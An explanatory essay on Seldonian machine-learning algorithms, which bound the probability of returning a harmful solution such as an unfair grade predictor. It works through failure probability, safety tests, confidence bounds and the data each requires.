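# Safety guarantees and expected performance in machine learning: what a bound on failure costs

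## Maximising an average and limiting the chance of harm

A machine-learning algorithm takes a set of data and returns a rule for handling new cases, such as a line that predicts university grades from exam scores. Designers usually build the algorithm to return the rule with the best average performance. They can instead build it to return a rule that does well on average while keeping the probability that the rule is harmful below a limit set by the user. Depending on the problem, this limit reduces accuracy, requires more data, or makes the algorithm sometimes return nothing. Below, a *learner* is a learning algorithm of either kind, and a *solution* is whatever it returns.

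Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues ran both kinds of learner on the same student records in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). The records contained nine entrance-exam scores for each of 43,303 students in Brazil, along with each student's average grade, on a scale from 0 to 4, for the first three semesters at university. Least squares regression, the textbook way to fit a line, had a slightly lower overall error, but on average it predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The two average errors were 0.28 grade points apart. The second learner had to keep that gap within 0.05 with a probability of about 95%, and its gap was 0.03.

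Which learner is better depends on how its predictions are used. A researcher who studies how well entrance exams forecast grades, and who decides nothing about any student, has good reason to choose the more accurate line. But UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the same work, notes that a university could use such predictions to filter applications. With a gap of 0.28, some women would then miss a cut-off they would have cleared if the errors had fallen evenly on both groups, and a small gain in average accuracy does little to make up for that.

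### Two problem statements

The symbol θ (theta) stands for one solution, such as a particular line, and Θ stands for the set of all solutions the learner could return. An *objective*, f, gives each solution a score, with higher scores better. In regression the usual score is the negative of the *mean squared error*, which is the average of the squared errors, where each error is the prediction minus the true value. Errors of 0.5, −0.5 and 1 grade points have squares of 0.25, 0.25 and 1, so their mean squared error is 0.5. The one-point error contributes twice as much to this average as the two half-point errors together.

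The average that a user cares about runs over future cases, each kind of case weighted by how often it occurs. Statisticians call such an average an *expected value* and write it E. With X for a student's exam scores, Y for the grade and θ(X) for the prediction, the objective is

f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²].

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has the future cases. The learner has a *training sample* of m past cases, (x₁, y₁) to (xₘ, yₘ), and from these it can compute an estimate:

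f̂(θ) = −(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

The standard goal of machine learning then fits on one line:

find θ\* in arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ.

"Arg max" means the solution at which f is largest, not the largest value of f. A learner with this goal replaces f with the estimate f̂ and returns the solution with the highest estimate. The goal accounts for a particular harm the user has in mind only if someone includes that harm in f or Θ.

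A *safety constraint* gives the harm a function of its own. The user defines g so that g(θ) ≤ 0 means "acceptable". For the grade predictions, let d(θ), the discrimination statistic, be the average prediction error for women minus the average prediction error for men. A user who can accept a gap of at most ε (epsilon) sets

g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε.

With ε = 0.05, a gap of 0.03 gives g = −0.02 and meets the constraint, while a gap of 0.28 gives g = 0.23 and breaks it. The number ε, called the *tolerance*, is in the same unit as the harm, here grade points. Thomas and colleagues argue that a user can therefore choose it without first analysing the data.

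The learner cannot simply discard every solution with g(θ) > 0 and search the rest, because g, like f, depends on averages over future cases, so nobody knows for certain which solutions to discard. Thomas and colleagues consider two ways around this and reject both. The first is to require that a solution θ be safe with probability at least 95%. This makes no sense for a fixed solution, which either stays within the tolerance or does not, so the probability is always 0 or 1. The second is to admit every solution that the data support as safe with 95% confidence, and then take the best of those. But each unsafe solution has up to a 5% chance of looking safe by luck, so the risk of admitting one grows with the number of candidates. With ten candidates the probability of returning an unsafe solution can reach 50%, and with twenty or more it can reach 100%.

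Their own formulation attaches the probability to the learner:

find a in arg max f(a), over all a in 𝒜, subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The letter a stands for a learner, and 𝒜 for the set of learners the designer will consider. D is the complete training data, and a(D) is the solution that learner a returns from D. Which past cases end up in D is random, so a(D) and g(a(D)) are random too. Pr is the probability over that draw of the data. The *failure probability* δ (delta) is the largest probability the user will allow that the learner returns a solution that breaks the constraint. The objective is still written f, but it now scores learners. For regression, f(a) is minus the expected squared error of the line that learner a returns, averaged over both possible training sets and future students. To limit several harms, the user writes a function g for each, with its own δ.

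A computer can carry out the search in the standard goal, but the search in the constrained goal falls to the algorithm's designer, who must find a procedure that keeps within δ before seeing the user's data. Thomas and colleagues see the main practical attraction as moving the work of preventing harm from users, who may know little statistics, to designers, who should know a good deal. Because finding the best learner in 𝒜 is generally intractable, they call a learner *Seldonian* if it provably satisfies the constraints and merely attempts to score well on f. The learner in the grade experiment was *quasi-Seldonian* because it relied on an approximate statistical bound, so its 95% is also approximate.

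The designer also has to allow for cases where the data do not support any solution well enough. A Seldonian learner may then return "no solution found", which the definition counts as meeting the constraint. A learner that always returns this is therefore Seldonian but useless, and only the objective f penalises it.

Setting δ to zero would require certainty, which no finite number of cases can provide because a random sample can be unrepresentative. An algorithm that had to be certain could never act, according to UMass Amherst.

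### Failure probability and harm rate

Setting δ = 0.05 does not mean accepting harm in 5% of cases. An example in the supplement to the *Science* paper shows the difference between δ and the rate of harm. A classifier labels tumours benign or malignant, and the harm is a false negative, a malignant tumour labelled benign. Each classifier has its own *harm rate*, p, which here is the share of malignant tumours it misses. Suppose the user requires p to be at most 0.1%, or ten missed tumours in every 10,000 malignant ones. In symbols, g(θ) = p(θ) − 0.001.

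The harm rate p measures how often one finished classifier harms patients, and the failure probability δ bounds the chance that a training run produces a classifier whose harm rate exceeds the limit. If 1,000 hospitals each collected their own data from the same population and ran the same learner with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most about 50 to get a classifier that misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumours. The other hospitals' classifiers would still miss some tumours, but within that limit. A hospital cannot tell from δ which group its own classifier is in.

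A patient with a malignant tumour faces both risks. Suppose that every run returns a classifier, and that any classifier outside the limit misses every tumour. Before training, the patient's chance of a missed diagnosis is then at most 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from δ. Tightening the limit on p from 0.1% to 0.01% would hardly change the total, whereas cutting δ to 0.001 would reduce it to about 0.2%. This worst case is surely too pessimistic, since a classifier that breaks the limit may break it by very little. But the constraint allows it, because δ bounds only how often the limit is broken, not by how much. A user who fears rare disasters more than frequent small overshoots has to define g to reflect this.

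Refusals make δ even harder to interpret, because it is a share of all training sets, including those on which the learner returns no solution. If a learner with δ = 0.05 refuses nine times in ten, up to half of the solutions it returns could break the constraint without violating the guarantee.

For the same reason, checking a stated δ by experiment takes many separate training sets. The grade experiment involved 43,303 training runs, but each run left out one student and trained on all the others, so the training sets were almost identical. The results show what the learner did with this body of data, but they are weak evidence about how often it would fail on fresh data from other students.

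### Origins

The idea of a rule that may fail with a small, stated probability came from the oil business. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, trace it to work for Standard Oil of New Jersey on the production and storage of heating oil. Company policy was to meet all demand, but some weather would push demand beyond anything the company could supply, and this had already happened several times. The planners first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, but weather does not act against the company on purpose. They then looked for a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time". *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) sets out the resulting method, which assumes that the probability distribution of the uncertain quantities is known. A user who has only a data set seldom knows it.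 *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) does not require that knowledge. It asks for a learner that, whatever the distribution of examples, has a probability of at least 1 − 1/h of returning a program that errs on at most a share 1/h of cases. Valiant used one number, h, for both bounds but remarked that two would be more precise, and later work on what is now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning uses two. His guarantee covers only the learner's accuracy, however, and does not let the user limit the chance of a separate harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) added this option in a preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, with a framework named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The *Science* paper of 2019 expanded the preprint.

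### Four quantities that trade against one another

Valiant illustrated his definition with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of a limited number of types. Somebody draws marbles at random and wants to be 99% sure of seeing every type, except perhaps some rare ones that together make up less than 1% of the urn. That 1% is comparable to a limit on p, and the 1% chance of failure is comparable to δ. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where S is the number of types and the missed types' share and the chance of failure are each limited to 1/h. With ten types, about 2,920 draws are enough when both limits are 1% (h = 100), and about 33,800 when both are 0.1% (h = 1,000).

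Unlike the urn example, a learning problem has an *expected performance* to maximise, as well as the *tolerance* ε, the *failure probability* δ and the *amount of data*. A user who wants a better value for one of these four generally has to accept a worse value for another. With the data fixed, a smaller ε excludes more solutions, possibly including the most accurate ones. A smaller δ requires stronger evidence, so the learner must either find a solution whose estimated harm is further below the limit, which may reduce accuracy, or refuse to return one. More data make the estimates more precise, so the learner can choose solutions closer to the limit, but the limit itself can still reduce accuracy. If the most accurate line has a gap of 0.28 among future students, no amount of data on past students will bring that gap within a tolerance of 0.05.

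The Brazilian records gave Thomas and colleagues' learner enough data to return a solution in every run with ε and δ both set to 0.05, and the visible drawback was the slightly higher error. A user who sets a much smaller δ and has only a small data set will probably get "no solution found".

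## How a learner tests its own solution before returning it

A learner that may answer "no solution found" needs a rule for when to do so. In the regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, the rule is a test on data that played no part in choosing the line:

1. Split the training data D into D₁, with 20% of the cases, and D₂, with the other 80%.
2. Use D₁ to pick a single line, the *candidate solution* θc, that looks accurate and also looks likely to pass the test.
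3. Use D₂ to compute a *confidence bound* on the candidate's gap, |d(θc)|. The true gap exceeds this number with a probability of at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is no larger than the tolerance ε. Otherwise return "no solution found".

Steps 3 and 4 are the *safety test*, and the guarantee comes entirely from them. A learner that picked its candidate at random would still be Seldonian, though it would return no solution nearly every time. Designers can therefore change step 2 as they like without having to prove the guarantee again.

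### Two formulas for the bound

To bound d, the learner computes a sample of differences, each with expected value d. It pairs a woman and a man from D₂ and subtracts his prediction error from hers. If the line predicts 0.2 grade points too little for her and 0.1 too much for him, the difference is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. The learner forms new pairs until one group runs out, leaving any surplus members of the larger group unused. This gives n differences, Z₁ to Zₙ.

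The average of these differences, Z̄, may be well below d by luck, so the learner adds a margin. One version of the algorithm takes the margin from *Hoeffding's inequality*, a theorem of 1963:

upper bound = Z̄ + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here b is the range of Z, meaning the distance between its smallest and largest possible values, and ln is the natural logarithm. The other version uses *Student's t-test*:

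upper bound = Z̄ + t · s/√n.

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of their spread, and t is a number from a standard table that depends on δ and n. For large samples and a 2.5% chance of error, t is about 1.96.

Both margins halve when the number of pairs quadruples. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest spread possible within the range, with every difference at one extreme or the other. The t-test uses the spread measured in the data, which is usually far smaller.

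The limit on |d| means that d must be between −ε and ε. The learner therefore computes an upper bound for Z and another for −Z, and compares the larger with ε. Each bound may be wrong with probability δ/2, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most δ. Thomas and colleagues halve δ because they want both bounds to hold at once, but this is slightly more cautious than the guarantee requires. A line's true gap cannot be both above ε and below −ε, so a line that breaks the limit can pass only if one particular bound fails, and that bound could be given a failure probability of δ instead of δ/2. With δ = 0.05, halving widens the Hoeffding margin by about 11% and the t-test margin by about 19%.

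The choice of formula matters a lot for the Brazilian grade data. The test part has about 34,600 students, and if half of them are women, n is about 17,300. If predictions, like grades, stay between 0 and 4, each error lies between −4 and 4, each difference lies between −8 and 8, and b is 16. With δ/2 = 0.025, the Hoeffding margin is 16 × √(ln 40 / 34,600), or about 0.165 grade points. This is more than three times the tolerance of 0.05, so even a line with no measured gap would fail. A t-test on the same pairs, with a standard deviation of one grade point, has a margin of about 0.015 and passes any line with a measured gap of up to 0.035.

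### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian versions

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution within the stated range, provided the cases are drawn independently, so the version that uses it is Seldonian. The t-test assumes that Z̄ is normally distributed. This is usually close to true for large samples but seldom exactly true, so the t-test version is only quasi-Seldonian.

The approximation can fail when harms are rare. If a solution harms one person in 1,000 and the test part holds 500 people, there is a 61% chance that none of them is harmed. In that case, the measured average and standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test's upper bound on the harm rate is also zero. Hoeffding's bound, with δ = 0.05, would be 5.5%, which is about 55 times the true rate but safer than an underestimate.

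Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate version on the ground that scientists routinely rely on t-tests, including in high-risk medical research. They ask designers to state every such assumption. They also object to calling a t-test learner Seldonian "for normally distributed data" and then letting people use it on data that are only roughly normal. The introductory tutorial for the Seldonian Toolkit, a software package for building and testing these learners, uses the t-test and describes its algorithms as quasi-Seldonian. The toolkit's list of later research includes machine-checked proofs of the guarantees. Such a proof can confirm that a guarantee follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit a given data set.

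### Picking a candidate that will pass

To choose a candidate, the learner uses D₁ to predict the bound that the safety test would produce for each line it considers. Least squares would choose the most accurate line even if its gap were large, and the safety test would then reject it every time. The prediction takes the average and the spread from D₁ but the sample size from D₂, because the test will run on D₂, which is larger. If the predicted bound is within ε, the line's score is its mean squared error, and lower is better. If the predicted bound is above ε, the score is a constant larger than any possible mean squared error, plus the amount by which the bound exceeds ε. Every line predicted to pass therefore scores better than every line predicted to fail. Lines predicted to fail score better the closer they are to passing, which steers the search towards acceptable lines.

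The t-test version doubles the margin when it makes this prediction. The candidate chosen by a search has usually had some luck on the search data, so it tends to do a little worse on fresh data. Thomas and colleagues explain that without the extra allowance, the learner would often return no solution when it could have returned one. The allowance reduces accuracy somewhat, because the candidate has to stay further inside the limit than the test requires. The search is also slower than ordinary least squares, which they note may be a concern for very large data sets.

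### Why the choice and the test need separate data

Both formulas assume the line was fixed before anyone looked at the pairs used to test it. If the search used those pairs, it would favour lines whose measured gap happened to be small in that sample. With ten unsafe candidates, the risk of returning one reaches the 50% mentioned earlier only if no two ever pass by luck on the same data. If they pass independently of each other, the risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

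If there are |Θ| possible solutions, the worst-case risk is min(1, δ|Θ|). Regression has infinitely many possible lines, so the formula gives 1, which is no guarantee. The real risk may be lower because nearly identical lines tend to pass or fail together, but the formula doesn't include this effect.

*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) treats keeping the status quo as always safe, much as a Seldonian learner treats a refusal. It distinguishes three events: some candidate's bound is wrong, some unsafe candidate passes, and the method returns an unsafe candidate. Each of the last two can happen only if the one before it does. If all the bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ, each event therefore has probability at most δ. If the bounds only hold separately, each with probability 1 − δ, the first two events can have probability greater than δ.

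A learner can still test several candidates if it makes each test stricter. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues describe a learner for insulin dosing that starts with a short list of l candidates and tests each with a failure probability of δ/l. Because the list does not depend on the data, the learner does not need to split the data. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) applies the same correction to planning problems in which a plan must work in most scenarios. Its method generates N candidate plans and checks them on n held-out scenarios with a margin of √(ln(N/δ) / 2n). With δ = 0.05, the margin for 100 candidates is only about 1.6 times the margin for one. The correction is valid only if the candidates are generated without using the held-out scenarios.

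The same reasoning applies when the learner returns no solution and the user changes the settings and tests a new candidate on the same test data, D₂. With up to five tests in all, the failure probability may rise from 5% to as much as 25%, regardless of the figure the software reports.

### What the guarantee covers

Because a refusal counts as meeting the constraint, the learner can fail in only one way, by returning a solution that is unsafe:

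Pr(returned and unsafe) ≤ δ.

A user who has just received a solution would rather know how often returned solutions are unsafe. That is a different probability, and the guarantee limits it only indirectly:

Pr(unsafe, given returned) ≤ δ / Pr(returned).

If δ = 0.05 and the learner returns a solution in only 10% of runs, up to half of the returned solutions can be unsafe. Suppose 1,000 universities each run the learner with too little data to choose well. At 900 of them the candidate line is just outside the safety limit, and 5% of these candidates, 45 in all, pass the test by luck. At the other 100 the candidate is safe, but the test is so imprecise that only 55 pass. The learner therefore returns 100 lines, 45 of them unsafe. The guarantee still holds, because 45 failures in 1,000 runs is less than 5%. With more data, if 900 of the candidates are safe and 95% of those pass, while 5 of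 the 100 unsafe ones also pass, fewer than 1% of the returned lines are unsafe.

An unsafe line that passes is also likely to be only slightly unsafe, at least when the test part is large. In the grade example with the t-test, a line whose true gap is exactly 0.05 passes about 2.5% of the time. A line with a true gap of 0.06 passes about 0.05% of the time, and one with a true gap of 0.07 passes a few times in a million. These figures depend on the normal approximation, and the formal guarantee does not limit how unsafe a passing line can be.

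Descriptions of the guarantee often blur the probability that a run returns an unsafe solution with the probability that a returned solution is unsafe. The Seldonian Toolkit defines the failure rate as the probability that a solution is unsafe despite having passed the safety test, which could mean either. The bound δ applies to the first, so an experiment to check it has to divide the number of unsafe returned solutions by the number of all runs, including those that refused to return a solution. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the *deployed* policy meets the constraints. This is the same guarantee only if whatever stays in use after a refusal also counts as meeting them.

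*Conformal Policy Control* also notes that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate an existing solution trained by someone else's algorithm. That is correct if regulating means adjusting the solution until it is safe. But the safety test does not depend on where a candidate came from, so it could accept or reject an outside model as long as nobody used the test data to build it.

### An experiment with a known answer

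An experiment that checks the guarantee needs many separate data sets and a way to know the true gap of every returned line. Thomas and colleagues got both by inventing a population of job applicants, half in group A and half in group B. Aptitudes in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in group A and −1 in group B. An applicant's résumé score is the true aptitude plus random noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. The learner has to predict aptitude from the score without seeing the group.

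Least squares treats the groups unequally here even with unlimited data. Because the scores are noisy, the most accurate line has a slope of only 2/3 and pulls every prediction towards the overall average of zero. On average it predicts a third of a point too little for group A and a third too much for group B, so d is −0.67. More generally, a line through zero with slope w has a gap of 2w − 2 and a mean squared error of 3w² − 4w + 2. The cost of the limit follows directly:

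| Line | Slope | Gap d | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Most accurate with a gap of at most 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| No gap | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Keeping the gap within 0.1 raises the mean squared error by 36%, even with unlimited data. With limited data, the error rises further because the learner has to choose a line between the last two rows to leave room for its margin.

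In this population, no value of w gives both groups nearly the same average *prediction* and nearly the same average error. The difference in average predictions is 2w, which is small only if w is near 0, while the difference in average errors is small only if w is near 1. If a user requires both differences to be small, a Seldonian learner should return "no solution found" with high probability. It would return the same result if the request were possible but there were too little data, so the user cannot tell from the result alone whether the request is impossible or the data are insufficient.

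Thomas and colleagues ran the learners 200 times at each of several sample sizes, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The Hoeffding version never returned a line that broke the limit, but it needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a line in more than half of the runs. The t-test version needed about 10,000, and its failure rate stayed below 5%. They also tried regressions that subtract a penalty for the gap instead of setting a limit. These always returned a line, but on small samples it often broke the limit.

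The Hoeffding version had no failures in 200 runs, which is good evidence that it fails much less often than δ allows. If the true failure rate were 1.5%, 200 runs without a failure would happen only about 5% of the time. At small sample sizes, though, the absence of failures means little, because the learner refused to return a solution nearly every time.

The formulas account for most of the data requirement. If aptitudes and predictions run from −3 to 3, as the setup assumes, the range b is 24, and the Hoeffding margin drops below 0.1 only at about 106,000 pairs. Because 80% of applicants go into the test part and each pair uses two, that requires about 266,000 applicants. (A normal distribution has no largest value, so the limits of −3 and 3 are an approximation, and even the Hoeffding guarantee is not quite exact here.) The t-test margin drops below 0.1 at only about 1,900 applicants.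 Much of the difference between 1,900 and 10,000 probably comes from choosing the candidate. With 10,000 applicants, 2,000 go into D₁ and make 1,000 pairs, so the estimate of d is typically off by about 0.045. A candidate that looks even-handed on D₁ can easily have a true gap close to half the tolerance, and the test's margin must then fit within what remains.

The 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues gives different figures, based on 2,000 runs, of about 500,000 applicants for the Hoeffding version and about 1,500 for the t-test version. The figures published in *Science* are better to use, both because they are later and because 1,500 applicants would be too few in the population described above. They would make about 600 test pairs, and the t-test margin alone would then be about 0.11, so even a line with no measured gap would nearly always fail.

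### The cost in the grade predictions

With the students' grades, the true distribution is unknown and the evidence is of a different kind. Least squares had a gap of −0.28. Thomas and colleagues also trained a small neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and both had a gap of −0.27, so the problem was not limited to linear models. The t-test learner still had a gap of 0.03, but in favour of women.

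Thomas and colleagues show the slightly higher mean squared error only in a bar chart, without printing the values. They also warn that the constrained learner does not predict every student's grade more accurately, which is a common misreading of the result. An average error near zero for women means that overestimates and underestimates of their grades cancel out, and individual predictions can still be far off.

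Two differences may explain why the loss in performance was slight here but 36% in the invented population. The gap to be closed was smaller here, 0.28 compared with 0.67. The learner also had nine exam scores, so it could shift weight from exams that widen the gap to exams that narrow it, whereas with a single résumé score it could change only the slope.

The training sets were almost identical, so the learner's 43,303 runs without a refusal provide little more evidence than a single success would. The runs do measure the gap fairly precisely for the line fitted to these records, because each student served once as a new case.

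### Five definitions of fairness

Another experiment on the same records comes closer to testing δ. Thomas and colleagues changed the task to predicting whether a student's average grade would be 3.0 or higher, and drew 250 random training sets at each of several sizes. They evaluated each returned classifier on a larger set of students from the remaining records. Small training sets share few students, so these runs are far more independent than the leave-one-out runs, although all the students still come from one pool.

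The user of this learner types in a definition of unfairness. UMass Amherst gives the example |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, where FN is the false negative rate, here the share of students with good grades whom the classifier wrongly predicts to have poor ones. The experiment used five definitions from the research literature:

| Definition | What must be similar for men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
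| Disparate impact | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Lower share at least 80% of the higher |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Difference of at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rate | Difference of at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | Difference of at most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | Tolerance of 0.35 |

The pairing method does not work for disparate impact, because disparate impact is a ratio and no sample has an average that is an unbiased estimate of it. The learner instead puts a confidence interval around each group's share and combines the two intervals in the least favourable way. Suppose the share predicted to reach 3.0 lies between 0.50 and 0.56 for women and between 0.60 and 0.66 for men. The ratio could then be as low as 0.50/0.66, or 0.76, so the classifier fails the test even though the midpoints give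 a ratio of 0.84.

Thomas and colleagues ran a Hoeffding version and a t-test version. Hoeffding's inequality is far more practical here than in the grade regression, because a yes-or-no outcome has a range of 1 instead of 16 and the tolerances are wider. Both versions kept their failure rates below 5% for all five fairness definitions at every sample size. Standard classifiers, which ignore fairness, were typically unfair at every size. Two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke the limit under at least one definition, and on small training sets they often broke it even under the definitions they were built for.

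That last result is the most telling, because some of the other comparisons are lopsided. Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact. The Fairlearn code came with only two of the five definitions, so the experimenters used equalized odds as a substitute for the other three. Both methods also always return a classifier, whereas a Seldonian learner can return none, and such a run counts as safe. Its low failure rate is therefore impressive only at sample sizes where it usually returned a classifier. Thomas and colleagues suggest using Fairlearn as one component of a Seldonian learner that rejects classifiers it predicts will be too unfair.

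Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that, with the safety test, accuracy was low in some cases, as was the share of runs that returned a classifier. With enough data, both versions consistently returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair. A tutorial in the Seldonian Toolkit repeats the experiment with 50 runs per sample size, to check only for the same general trends. Fifty runs are too few to check δ closely, because a learner that fails 5% of the time would average 2.5 failures and one that fails 10% of the time would average five, and chance could easily hide that difference.

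## What a smaller failure probability costs

Cutting the failure probability by a factor of ten takes more data, but nowhere near ten times as much. For the Hoeffding version of the learner, the increase follows from the margin in its safety test. The learner can return a line only if b√(ln(1/δ) / 2n) is no larger than the tolerance ε. Solving for n, the number of test pairs, gives

n ≥ b² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

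The required number of pairs, n, grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so every tenfold cut in δ adds the same number of pairs. It is also proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε quadruples n. The t-test behaves similarly, because its margin, t · s/√n, fits within ε once n reaches t²s²/ε², and for small δ, t² grows roughly in proportion to ln(1/δ).

### Sample sizes for the job applicants

The invented population of job applicants allows exact figures. A line with no gap has a slope of 1, so its error for each applicant is just the noise in the résumé score, which has a variance of 1. The learner subtracts one applicant's error from another's. The variances of independent errors add up, so each difference has a variance of 2. With ε = 0.1, and with δ halved between the two directions as before, the learner needs these numbers of test pairs:

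| Failure probability δ | t-test margin falls to 0.1 | Line with no gap passes the t-test nine times in ten | Hoeffding margin falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 768 | 2,600 | 106,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,327 | 3,560 | 153,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,166 | 4,870 | 219,000 |
| One in a million | 4,786 | 8,550 | 418,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, δ falls by a factor of 50,000, while the number of pairs needed rises about sixfold for the t-test margin and about fourfold for the Hoeffding margin. Halving the tolerance increases the number of pairs more than most of these reductions in δ do. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the t-test margin needs 3,073 pairs, more than it needs for δ = 0.001 at the original tolerance.

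For planning, the pass rate matters more than the number of pairs at which the margin reaches 0.1. With 768 pairs, the margin is 0.1 and a line passes only if its measured gap is exactly zero, so a pass is possible but unlikely. The full learner also needs data to choose its candidate. With 10,000 applicants, its pass rate is about 60%, according to a rough calculation that includes the sampling error in both parts of the data. This fits the threshold that Thomas and colleagues report in *Science*.

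One formula in their supplement, which predicts the Hoeffding version's margin during the search, does not fit their results. It uses the number of people in the test part, but the test will have only half as many pairs, so the predicted margin is about 29% too small. The search would then pick lines that seem likely to pass narrowly, and nearly all would fail, however large the sample. The same formula in the 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues lacks a 2 in the denominator, which happens to cancel the error. The code behind the published results presumably did something similar.

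The figures in the bottom row of the t-test columns hold in this example because the invented errors follow a normal distribution, but there is little reason to trust them for other data. With 4,786 pairs, the Berry–Esseen theorem guarantees only that the normal approximation puts the stated probability off by no more than around 0.01, which is 10,000 times the δ the user asked for.

### Paying in accuracy or in refusals

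With a fixed amount of data, lowering δ first reduces accuracy and then leads to refusals. If the margin is below ε, the line's gap can be as large as h = ε − margin. The best line with a gap of h has a mean squared error of 1 − h + 0.75h².

Suppose the test part has 2,000 pairs and ε is 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the t-test margin is 0.062, which leaves room for a gap of 0.038 and gives an error of 0.963. With δ = 0.01, the room shrinks to 0.019 and the error rises to 0.982. With δ = 0.001, the margin is 0.104, and the learner refuses every line. (A line that uses all the room passes only about half the time, so a learner that wants to pass reliably has to give up slightly more accuracy.)

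A small δ raises the error by at most about 10%, from 0.91, the lowest possible within the tolerance, to 1.00. The limit itself adds 36%. In other problems, the maximum increase depends on how well the safest available solution performs, and it can be very large if that solution is nearly useless.

### Rare harms and clean records

When a harm either happens or does not, the simplest evidence of safety is a run of cases without it. A solution with harm rate p gets through n independent cases without harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is at the limit, this probability must be no more than δ, so

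n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p), or about ln(1/δ) / p.

With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the user needs about 3/p cases. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A limit of one in a million takes about 3 million cases. In the tumour example, a limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 malignant tumours in the test part, with none missed. Benign tumours would not count. Cutting δ to 0.001 would raise the requirement to 6,905, and tightening the limit to 0.01% instead would raise it to about 30,000.

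Here the data requirement grows with 1/p rather than 1/p², because an event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is small. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance, so it would require about 1.5 million cases without a miss to support the limit of 0.1%.

A user who insists on a clean record will reject many safe solutions. A classifier that misses 0.05% of malignant tumours is twice as good as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tumours without a miss. The user can allow some misses and test more cases. These are the figures for a limit of 0.1% and δ = 0.05:

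| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Miss rate at which a classifier passes nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0.004% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 0.011% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 0.018% |
| 10 | About 16,960 | 0.041% |

A team that expects its classifier's miss rate to be about half the limit should therefore plan to test it on well over 10,000 malignant tumours. The user has to choose the row before the test, because someone who plans for zero misses, sees one, and then continues to 4,742 cases gives the classifier two chances to pass.

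The clean-record test also protects patients better than δ alone suggests. The patient's worst-case risk of about 5.1% was calculated by assuming that a classifier outside the limit might miss every tumour, but such a classifier could never pass this test. A classifier with miss rate p passes the test and then misses a given patient's tumour with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 2,995, this is never more than about 0.012%, or one in 8,100, provided that a refusal does not cause missed diagnoses of its own. A user who cares about the total risk to a patient should therefore calculate it from the test, because using only δ and p can overstate it by a factor of several hundred.

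### Bounds that use the variance

The widest spread that Hoeffding's inequality allows for corresponds to a variance of b²/4. For the job applicants this is 144, although the true variance is 2. *Bernstein's inequality* takes advantage of a small variance, but as *STaR-Bets* (2025) points out, the user has to know the variance or an upper limit for it beforehand. *Empirical Bernstein* bounds use the variance measured in the sample instead. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published a widely used version in 2009:

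upper bound = Z̄ + √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The middle term resembles the t-test margin. The last term accounts for the chance that the sample missed rare extreme values and so underestimates the variance. It contains the full range b but shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n, so it matters less as the sample grows. Unlike the t-test, the bound holds for every distribution within the range.

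For the job applicants, reducing this margin to 0.1 at δ = 0.05 takes about 5,600 pairs, compared with 106,000 under Hoeffding's inequality. When δ is one in a million, it takes about 19,400 pairs instead of 418,000.

For the Brazilian grades, the empirical Bernstein margin is 0.032, on the same assumptions that gave margins of 0.165 for Hoeffding's inequality and 0.015 for the t-test. This is below the tolerance of 0.05, so a fully Seldonian learner could have returned a line from the same records if the line's measured gap was at most 0.018. The line that the t-test learner found had a gap of 0.03 and would probably have failed, so the user would have lost some more accuracy to get a guarantee that doesn't rely on the normal approximation.

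The proportion of extra data needed for a guarantee falls as δ gets smaller. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) gives the limiting width for large samples, before division by √n, as σ√(2 ln(4/α)), where σ is the true standard deviation and α is the total failure probability for both directions. At α = 0.05, this is 51% wider than the normal approximation, so the user needs 2.3 times as much data. At α = 10⁻⁶, it is only 13% wider, and the user needs 1.3 times as much. A user who wants a very small δ therefore has little reason to rely on a t-test, at least if the range is known and the sample is large.

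When each outcome is either harmful or not, the binomial distribution gives an exact interval for the harm rate, called the *Clopper–Pearson* interval. It contains every harm rate under which the observed number of harms would not be too unlikely. The table of allowed misses comes from the same calculation.

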